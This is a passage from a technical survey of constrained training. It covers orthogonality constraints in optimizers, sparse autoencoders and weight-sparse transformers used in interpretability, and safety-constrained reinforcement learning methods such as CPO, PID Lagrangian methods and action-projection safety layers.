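$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\tau/\eta)^2}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{510}$$

This is 98% at $\eta = 0.01$ but only 25% at $\eta = 0.0005$, so constrained training also loses updates once the learning rate has decayed.

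With normal precision the benefit was much smaller. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 12.99 with Muon, 12.92 with Muon and Hyperball, and 12.85 with MACRO's Frobenius version. An and colleagues also found that fixing the norm of the whole matrix worked better than fixing the norm of every row or column. The separate spheres that succeeded had learned lengths, so their success doesn't contradict this finding. Hu and colleagues found that separate spheres without learned lengths did about as well as Hyperball in shorter runs and slightly worse in the longest.

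### Re-examining earlier gains

Hu and colleagues also re-examined five methods whose inventors had reported gains from orthogonality. Two of them, POET and Pion, train language models by rotating weight matrices. The released code for both put the AdamW baseline at a disadvantage by storing it in bfloat16. Storing everything in 32-bit format cut POET's lead in a short run from 0.031 to 0.009. In a separate series, POET led AdamW by 0.370 after 0.59 billion tokens but trailed it by 0.019 after 30.1 billion. Pion's reported lead was 0.035. In a new run with longer stretches of text, it trailed AdamW by 0.015 with the baseline in bfloat16 and by 0.095 with the baseline in 32-bit format. These comparisons used one run per setting, but the 0.080 difference between the two Pion results is more than twice Pion's reported lead.

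StelLA fine-tunes a model by learning a low-rank change whose factors have perpendicular columns of length one. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning with Llama-3-8B, the average accuracies were:

| Constraint on the factors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| None, with strong weight decay | 86.4% |
| Columns of length one | 86.7% |
| Columns of length one and perpendicular | 86.6% |

Controlling the size of the columns produced the whole gain, and ordinary weight decay produced most of it.

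The evidence on the fourth method, PSOFT, is less clear. It learns a rotation within a subspace of the original weights. Replacing the rotation with a matrix constrained only to have rows of length one raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.1% at the learning rates chosen on validation data, but when both versions used the same lower rate, PSOFT was 0.2 points more accurate. Orthogonality doesn't seem necessary in PSOFT, though it may not do any harm.

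### Different constraints for different layers

The fifth claim comes from *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, in which Yoshihara (2026) asked whether attention layers need a different constraint from feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Yoshihara trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model under the Stiefel constraint and under DGram, a looser constraint that keeps the columns perpendicular but lets their lengths vary.

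| Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.3855 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.3679 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.3544 |
| DGram | DGram | unstable |
| DGram | Stiefel | unstable |

Attention multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. If the query and key matrices grow, so can the scores. When one of $T$ scores exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, the others together receive a weight of at most $(T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}$. For 1,024 tokens and $\Delta = 20$, that is about two millionths. The softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores, so little gradient passes through it. Feed-forward layers have no softmax over tokens, and they tolerated large singular values.

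Both constraints keep the columns perpendicular, so perpendicularity alone was not enough to stabilize attention. The unstable runs lacked a limit on the columns' size. Yoshihara applied no weight decay to the constrained matrices, used one random seed, and gave every configuration the same settings. He warns that retuning might stabilize DGram attention.

Hu and colleagues tested the assignment on their 360-million-parameter model by keeping one type of layer at $d = 1$ and changing the other. DGram in the feed-forward layers, where Yoshihara had found it helpful, raised the loss by 0.0126. Perpendicular blocks of 32 rows in the attention layers raised it by 0.0032. DGram in the attention layers raised it by 0.0103, but the model finished training, perhaps because this version used weight decay. This was not a replication, because Hu and colleagues constrained blocks instead of whole matrices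 and used a different training recipe. Their results still suggest that something other than perpendicularity caused Yoshihara's improvement over the unconstrained model, since he did not test a model that constrained only the row or column lengths.

Hu and colleagues found a similar case in an image generator they trained on ImageNet. Without normalization of queries and keys, AdamW and the $d = 1$ model each diverged in one of three runs, while models with perpendicular blocks and a single learned scale per block never did. Those blocks limited the size of the attention scores. Normalizing the queries and keys removed the divergences for every method and gave better images.

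### Controls that match the side effects

Because a constraint nearly always changes several things at once, Hu and colleagues recommend a series of comparisons in which each model adds one ingredient to the previous one. For orthogonality, the series starts with a well-tuned unconstrained model. The next model controls row lengths as the orthogonality constraint does, but not the angles between rows. Another model restores the freedom that the constraint removes. Every model needs its own tuned learning rate and the same numerical precision. Each also needs a full-length run, because POET's early lead later reversed.

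The question remains open for soft penalties, which Hu and colleagues did not test. A penalty that fades out, like the one Bansal and colleagues used, might still help a language model early in training without restricting it at the end. The matching control would penalize only row lengths, on the same schedule.

The same reasoning applies to Subspace Tuning, whose projection also makes each update much smaller. A useful control would remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and scale the remaining update to match Subspace Tuning's. If the model then forgot just as little, the choice of protected directions would not explain why it kept its abilities.

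## Unit-length and sparse features in interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal activations produce its behaviour. Single neurons are a poor unit of analysis because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space.

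A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The vectors $d_i$ form the *dictionary*. An encoder computes the $f_i$ from $x$ with one matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Only a few features should be active on any input, so training minimizes

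$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term is an *L1 penalty*, a fixed penalty on the sum of the activations. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features.

### Why the dictionary needs a length rule

Without a rule for the length of $d_i$, training can lower the penalty without making the features any sparser. Suppose $x = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and one feature reconstructs $x$ exactly:

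| Activation $f$ | Vector $d$ | Length of $d$ | Reconstruction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (3, 4) | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | (60, 80) | 100 | (3, 4) | 0.005 |

A sparse autoencoder can reduce the L1 penalty on its feature activations without changing its output by shrinking the activations and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate. This works even with a thousand active features, so the penalty no longer favours using few of them. Bricken and colleagues therefore required every dictionary vector to have length one.

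They first enforced this by resetting the lengths after each Adam step. The constraint then held, but the loss kept pushing the vectors to grow. Let $r = x - \hat x$ be the reconstruction error. If the encoder gives the best activation for an active feature, the derivative of the loss with respect to $f_i$ is zero, so $d_i^\top r = \lambda/2$. The gradient with respect to $d_i$ is $-2 f_i r$, and its component along $d_i$ is

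$$-2 f_i\, d_i^\top r = -\lambda f_i$$

This component is negative, so gradient descent lengthens $d$ on every input that activates the feature. In the example, the best activation is 4.95 and the component is $-0.495$. The gradient has no other component because $d$ already points in the right direction. But Adam's first step would add the same amount to both entries of $d$, so after the reset $d$ would point slightly the wrong way.

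Their second method removes the part of the gradient parallel to $d_i$ before passing it to Adam. In the example, the whole gradient is parallel to $d_i$, so the vector doesn't move. In general, the vectors still need rescaling after the step. Bricken and colleagues report "a small but real reduction in total loss" but give no figure, and they describe the evidence for their training choices as partly anecdotal.

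The researchers also had to account for Adam's stored state when they revived dead features, which had stopped activating on any input. At four points in training, they pointed each dead feature's vector at an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, rescaled the vector to length one, and reset Adam's state for every weight they had changed. This produced more interpretable features, although each round still caused a spike in the loss.

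Capping the vectors' length at one, instead of fixing it there, is enough to stop the trick of shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. The feasible set for each vector is then the solid unit ball, which is convex, instead of only its surface. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit this idea to an earlier update from Anthropic and note that it can help separate useful directions from useless ones, but they kept the length fixed at one for simplicity.

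### Dropping the constraint

In April 2024 the Anthropic team removed the length rule altogether. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the new loss as

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

If we divide $f_i$ by any positive number and multiply $d_i$ by the same number, both $f_i d_i$ and $f_i \|d_i\|$ stay the same, so neither term of the loss changes. In the table above, $5 \times 1$, $2.5 \times 2$ and $0.05 \times 100$ all equal 5, so all three rows now have a penalty of 0.5.

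Every autoencoder trained this way has an exact equivalent with unit vectors. The conversion divides each $d_i$ by its length and multiplies that feature's encoder weights and bias by the same length, which scales $f_i$ to match. The team does this once, after training. The approach is similar to the reparameterizations described earlier, and as with weight normalization, short vectors turn faster. At the team's suggested starting length of 0.1, a perpendicular step turns a vector ten times as far as the same step turns a unit vector.

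The team believed this was its most important change since 2023. The new recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead without any resetting, and it worked for dictionaries of several million features, where the old recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical features. But the new recipe also changed the initialization, the learning-rate schedule and the way $\lambda$ rises early in training. The team had not tested every change separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new penalty.

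Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), from January of that year, keeps the multiplication by length but replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i\, \|d_i\|\big)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1. With unit vectors, the penalty is $0.9993\,\lambda$ for an activation of 1 and almost exactly $\lambda$ for an activation of 5, so it approximately counts the active features. Each feature also has a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and a small extra penalty on inactive features helps keep them from becoming permanently inactive. The optimizer is ordinary Adam without weight decay, which suits the method because weight decay would make the vectors' lengths matter again.

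### How an L1 penalty biases the activations

Fixing the feature vectors' lengths does not stop an L1 penalty from shrinking the activations. For example, $(x-2)^2 + |x|$ is smallest at $x = 1.5$, where its derivative $2(x-2) + 1$ is zero, but without the penalty the minimum would be at $x = 2$. This penalty subtracts 0.5 from every value above 0.5 and sets smaller positive values to zero.

The hard alternative keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which is the projection onto $k$-sparse vectors from the section on projecting weights. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit vectors and $k = 1$:

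| Best-fitting values | With the L1 penalty | Keeping the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.3 | 1.5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 2 and 1.8 | 1.5 and 1.3 | 2 and 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.3 and 0 |

Keeping only the largest value leaves that value unbiased, but the number of values kept is the same for every input, so this method discards 1.8 in the second row and keeps 0.3 in the third.

The L1 penalty does not directly control how many features are active on each input. With $\lambda = 5$, Anthropic's 2024 autoencoders averaged 39 active features per input on a one-layer model and 70 on one layer of a four-layer model. The count was also unstable. In some cases, halving the total number of features and training for twice as long changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but lowered the active count by 30%.

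### TopK and gated autoencoders

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses the hard rule under the name *TopK*, keeping only the $k$ largest activations. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty on the activations, so shrinking them has no benefit. The lengths of the feature vectors can still affect which activations are among the $k$ largest.

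At equal sparsity, the TopK autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without measures to prevent dead features.

The autoencoder's reconstructions still lacked much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with these reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does. They consider this measure misleading because zeroing the activations worsens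 predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the L1 penalty but limited what it could bias by applying it to only one part of the encoder. In their *gated* autoencoder, that part determines which features are active, and another computes how strongly. In tests on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated autoencoders typically needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones for similar accuracy, even though the ordinary ones had 50% larger dictionaries to equalize training compute. Human raters who mostly did not know which type they were seeing found the features about equally interpretable.

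Both teams checked how much of their improvement came from removing shrinkage. Gao and colleagues froze the dictionary and the choice of active features, then recomputed the best activations. These were larger on average than the originals for the ReLU autoencoder but not for TopK, which confirms the bias. Correcting the bias closed only part of the gap between the two autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added learned corrections to a frozen ordinary autoencoder, which removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gated version's gain. The L1 penalty therefore seems to do harm mostly by making the autoencoder learn worse directions, which rescaling the activations afterwards can't fix.

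TopK still fixes the number of active features for each input, which is a drawback, and Gao and colleagues would prefer to constrain the average number. A variant called BatchTopK does roughly this by applying the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others.

### Sparse does not always mean interpretable

Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for what they want, features that each have one clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues give an example where even the strictest sparsity fails. Suppose four equally common contexts each predict a different next token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for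 a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in real models trained so that neurons usually activated alone, and they gave up on making language models interpretable through sparse activations.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) had more success with wide layers. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer activate at a time. To score a neuron, they had another language model describe it from examples and then use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same width scored 0.667. Fewer neurons probably have to represent several meanings in a wide layer,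 but the result comes from one small model trained on very simple text.

This model's neurons are known, so Korznikov and colleagues also used it to test autoencoders. They trained a TopK autoencoder on one layer's outputs with the correct number of features and the correct $k$. On average, the closest dictionary vector to each true neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Transcoders also scored higher than autoencoders when both used BatchTopK or the Matryoshka design, which learns nested dictionaries. Satisfying the correct sparsity constraint exactly was therefore not enough to recover the features the model used.

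### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also make the weights sparse, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They steadily lowered the share of entries they kept from 100% to its target over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where they enforced activation sparsity.

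The gradients and both of Adam's running averages stayed dense, so a weight at zero can return, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. As with the sparse projections described earlier, an early choice of which weights to keep can be hard to undo, though starting dense delays that choice. Storing Adam's averages for only the most important weights would save memory, but it always hurt training noticeably. Requiring each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights left fewer dead neurons but raised the loss, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use this rule again.

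They also set Adam's $\epsilon$ to 0.1, ten million times the usual value. Wherever $\sqrt{v}$ is much smaller than 0.1, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number, so the mismatch between its rescaling and an ordinary projection should be small.

On a toy language task, a soft penalty based on a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights gave slightly higher loss than this hard rule at every sparsity level. At high strengths, the penalty often switched off all the weights, after which the model could not learn, so it had to be given a floor.

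The researchers measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of neurons and other nodes that does the task when everything else is fixed at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the text so far. This method suggested that long lists would confuse the model, and tests showed that they confused both it and similarly capable dense models.

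Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and more interpretable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train frontier models this way and instead suggest training sparse models to imitate a dense one on narrow, important behaviour such as refusal or deception.

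### Testing the circuits and the weights

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that they can misrepresent the model. One test used a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the correct pronoun. In another test, the full model chose the correct pronoun about 81% of the time on a new kind of sentence, while many of its circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

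Drori blames the circuit search rather than the sparse training. The search also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made those circuits less faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by testing single weights in the full model. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule held up on ten new text samples.

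| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to interpret. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule does not explain what a weight does.

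Other researchers have started to use the method at lower sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies it to a model with about 416 million parameters that learns steps of mathematical proofs, with 25% to 90% of the weights at zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists the extra compute and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

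## Safety limits in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a network called the *policy* learns by trial and error. It observes a situation and chooses an action, and training adjusts its weights to raise its expected total reward. A robot may learn to reach a target quickly by knocking over whatever stands in its way. To prevent this, one can limit the harm the policy may cause, ideally throughout training and not only at the end.

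### A limit on expected cost

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost, such as 1 for every step in a dangerous area, and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

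Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count less. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that this should be the standard way to state safety requirements.

The limit applies to the average over many attempts, or *episodes*, so single episodes can exceed it. Ray and colleagues' benchmark, Safety Gym, allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. An agent with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets that limit exactly.

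*Saute RL* (2022) gives the spread of costs for a simulated car during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrange multiplier with PID control | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control lowered the mean, but its worst episodes were worse than with no constraint. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's observations, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. Its task reward was 2.81, compared with 2.96 for the unconstrained agent, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

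### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, CPO, that tries to satisfy the limit after every update instead of only at the end. It first runs the current policy and uses the recorded episodes to estimate the gradient $g$ of the expected reward, the gradient $b$ of the expected cost, and the current excess $c = J_C - d$. It then looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that solves

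$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

The objective and the first constraint are linear approximations of the reward and the cost. The second constraint is a *KL trust region*, which limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update. The KL divergence between the old and new policies and its gradient are both zero at $\Delta = 0$, so the divergence is approximately quadratic for small changes, with its curvature given by $H$.

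The solution has the form

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are the multipliers of the trust region and the cost limit. CPO computes both from scratch at every update, while an ordinary Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from the last one. The same matrix $H$ rescales both gradients, so the mismatch between Adam and a Euclidean projection doesn't arise.

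If the policy is so far above the limit that no change within the trust region can fix it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step* that lowers the cost as fast as possible:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

For example, suppose there are two weights, $H$ is the identity, $\delta = 0.005$, $g = (1, 1)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. The trust region is then a disc of radius 0.1, and only the second weight affects the cost.

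| Excess cost $c$ | Step $\Delta$ | What the step does |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | (0.071, 0.071) | follows the reward gradient |
| −0.05 | (0.087, 0.05) | uses up the remaining allowance |
| 0 | (0.1, 0) | keeps the cost constant |
| 0.05 | (0.087, −0.05) | returns to the limit and still gains reward |
| 0.2 | (0, −0.1) | recovery step, which leaves an excess of 0.1 |

Finally, CPO shortens the step if necessary until the estimated cost and the estimated KL divergence are both within their limits.

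### Why a constrained update can still violate the limit

All these checks use estimates. CPO predicts the new policy's cost from the situations that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that, even with perfect estimates and no straight-line approximation, the new cost can be as high as

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

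where $\epsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any one situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. This is a worst case, and the actual excess is usually far smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to rule out serious violations.

Sampling adds another error. For most of their robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes per update. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.6. A policy with a true expected cost of 30 could then easily appear to meet a limit of 25. Shortening the step doesn't reduce this error, because CPO tests the shorter step on the same episodes.

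Achiam and colleagues reduced these violations by constraining a deliberately pessimistic cost, made by adding a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the original cost. In their tests, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while the cost under a Lagrange multiplier often overshot or undershot the limit. In one run, the multiplier had fallen while a four-legged robot was still clumsy. When the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did even worse on this task, since a coefficient of 1 led to very high costs and a coefficient of 5 produced a robot that never earned any reward.

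### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result on the 18 tasks in Safety Gym. Their Lagrangian agents added a multiplier to two standard training methods, TRPO and PPO. TRPO is essentially CPO without the cost limit, and PPO replaces the trust region with a simpler rule that discourages large changes in the action probabilities. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO, where "violation" is the amount by which the final expected cost exceeds the limit.

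| Method | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian agents largely because it broke the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors, which probably mattered more on these harder tasks. They also left out the pessimistic cost from the 2017 version, tuned each method by hand and used three random seeds. The comparison may therefore be somewhat unfair to CPO, but Achiam helped write both papers, which makes a careless implementation less likely.

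The Lagrangian agents kept violations low but gave up much of their reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit by achieving almost nothing, with a relative reward of 0.0.

The Lagrangian agents also oscillated, as multipliers often do. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced the PI control described earlier, along with a derivative term. At update $k$, with $e_k = J_C - d$, their rule is

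$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, e_k - e_{k-1})\big), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + e_k)$$

The last term in the first formula raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost rises from 10 to 20, $K_P = K_D = 0.1$ and $I_k = 0$. The multiplier is then $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, so the policy is already penalized. A plain multiplier that starts at zero would stay at zero until the cost passed 25.

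On Safety Gym, proportional control removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. Raising the integral gain $K_I$ from 0.001 to 0.1 also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the agent learned less. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined gradient by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier $\lambda$ would otherwise cause a very large step.

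### Newer benchmarks

These methods are still the usual baselines. *CSPO* (2026), for instance, compares its new algorithm with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version on nine tasks from Safety Gym's successor.

In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, the PID agent consistently met the limits and most often had the best overall results. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits, but its multiplier kept fluctuating and it often earned the lowest reward. The Sauté agent exceeded the limit in several environments, although its costs had been close to zero in the car test. *Saute RL*, however, had found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. The best method therefore seems to depend on the task.

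Tight cost limits are especially difficult. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six simple tasks with a cost limit of 0.5, relaxed to that level because both methods struggled with smaller limits. Within a million steps, PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge on any of the six tasks, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly, and CPO failed to converge on four. On the other two, CPO found the best policy and roughly met the limit, but much more slowly than an agent with a *shield*, a filter that blocks actions that are too risky. These results are discouraging for rare but serious harms, where the limit must be close to zero.

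The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier is often not enough for physical systems, which may need separate safeguards during training and use.

### Replacing unsafe actions

One such safeguard leaves the weights alone and projects each action. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* after the policy. It predicts how an action $a$ will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, using the approximation

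$$c(s') \approx c(s) + h(s)^\top a$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one and a small network computes $h(s)$. If the prediction exceeds the limit $C$, the layer executes the nearest action that meets it:

$$a^* = a - \frac{\max\big(0,\; c(s) + h^\top a - C\big)}{h^\top h}\, h$$

For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and $h = 0.1$. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95. The layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, which brings the ball exactly to the limit. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable when an agent is near only one wall.

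On four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, no agent with the safety layer hit a wall. Agents that were instead penalized for coming close to a wall hit one in a significant share of episodes, at all six penalty distances tested. On the two spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing and restarting.

These results do not prove that the layer is always safe. The prediction is only approximate, and Dalal and colleagues set the limits a short distance inside the real walls to allow for momentum. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the prediction network, and some of those episodes could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues suggest using a conservative limit while collecting this data, with a backup controller that takes over when the system reaches that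 limit.

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, handle many limits at once by solving a small optimization problem at every step. Their robot arm had 36 limits on its joints and 20 on collisions, which they derived from the robot's known geometry instead of learning them. The correction took about 4 milliseconds per step, and no collisions occurred in simulated training. They also compared what the policy should learn from, its own proposal or the corrected action:

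| Training method | Episodes to reach a reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Correct the action, learn from the proposal | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Correct the action, learn from the correction | never | – |
| Learn from both, with a penalty on the proposal | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The training method assumes that the actions came from the policy itself. Learning only from the corrections probably failed because the corrected actions were too far from anything the policy would have proposed.

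### Many proposals, one executed action

Projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. Suppose any action up to 1 is safe and the reward is $-(a - 0.5)^2$, so the best action is 0.5. The last column subtracts the squared size of the correction:

| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
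| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | −4.25 |

Without the penalty, proposals of 2 and 3 earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards 1. The penalty makes the reward increase steadily as the proposal approaches 1. From there, the ordinary reward moves the proposal to 0.5.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect *action aliasing* and compares two ways of training with projection. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, and the policy learns from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the future reward of each proposed action. A perfect critic would predict the same reward for all proposals that are projected to the same action, giving the policy no gradient between them, but a real critic has errors that can leave some slope. The second treats the projection as the policy's last layer. The gradient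 in the blocked direction is then always zero, as in the projection layers discussed earlier.

With a policy that always proposes the same action in the same situation, the first way did clearly better than the second on three of four control tasks and about equally well on the fourth. The second way sometimes failed to converge. Adding a penalty on the correction fixed this, and the better of two penalized versions matched or beat the first way with its own penalty on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The two ways give identical updates for a common type of policy that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution.

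A penalty on only the current correction has no effect once the proposed action reaches the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues' alternative trains another critic to predict future corrections, so it can also discourage safe actions that lead to them. This version did better on three tasks, but the simpler penalty did better on a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles.

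The penalty coefficient still needs tuning, and on one task a large value badly hurt performance. But the projection keeps the executed action safe whatever the coefficient is, so a poor choice affects only learning.

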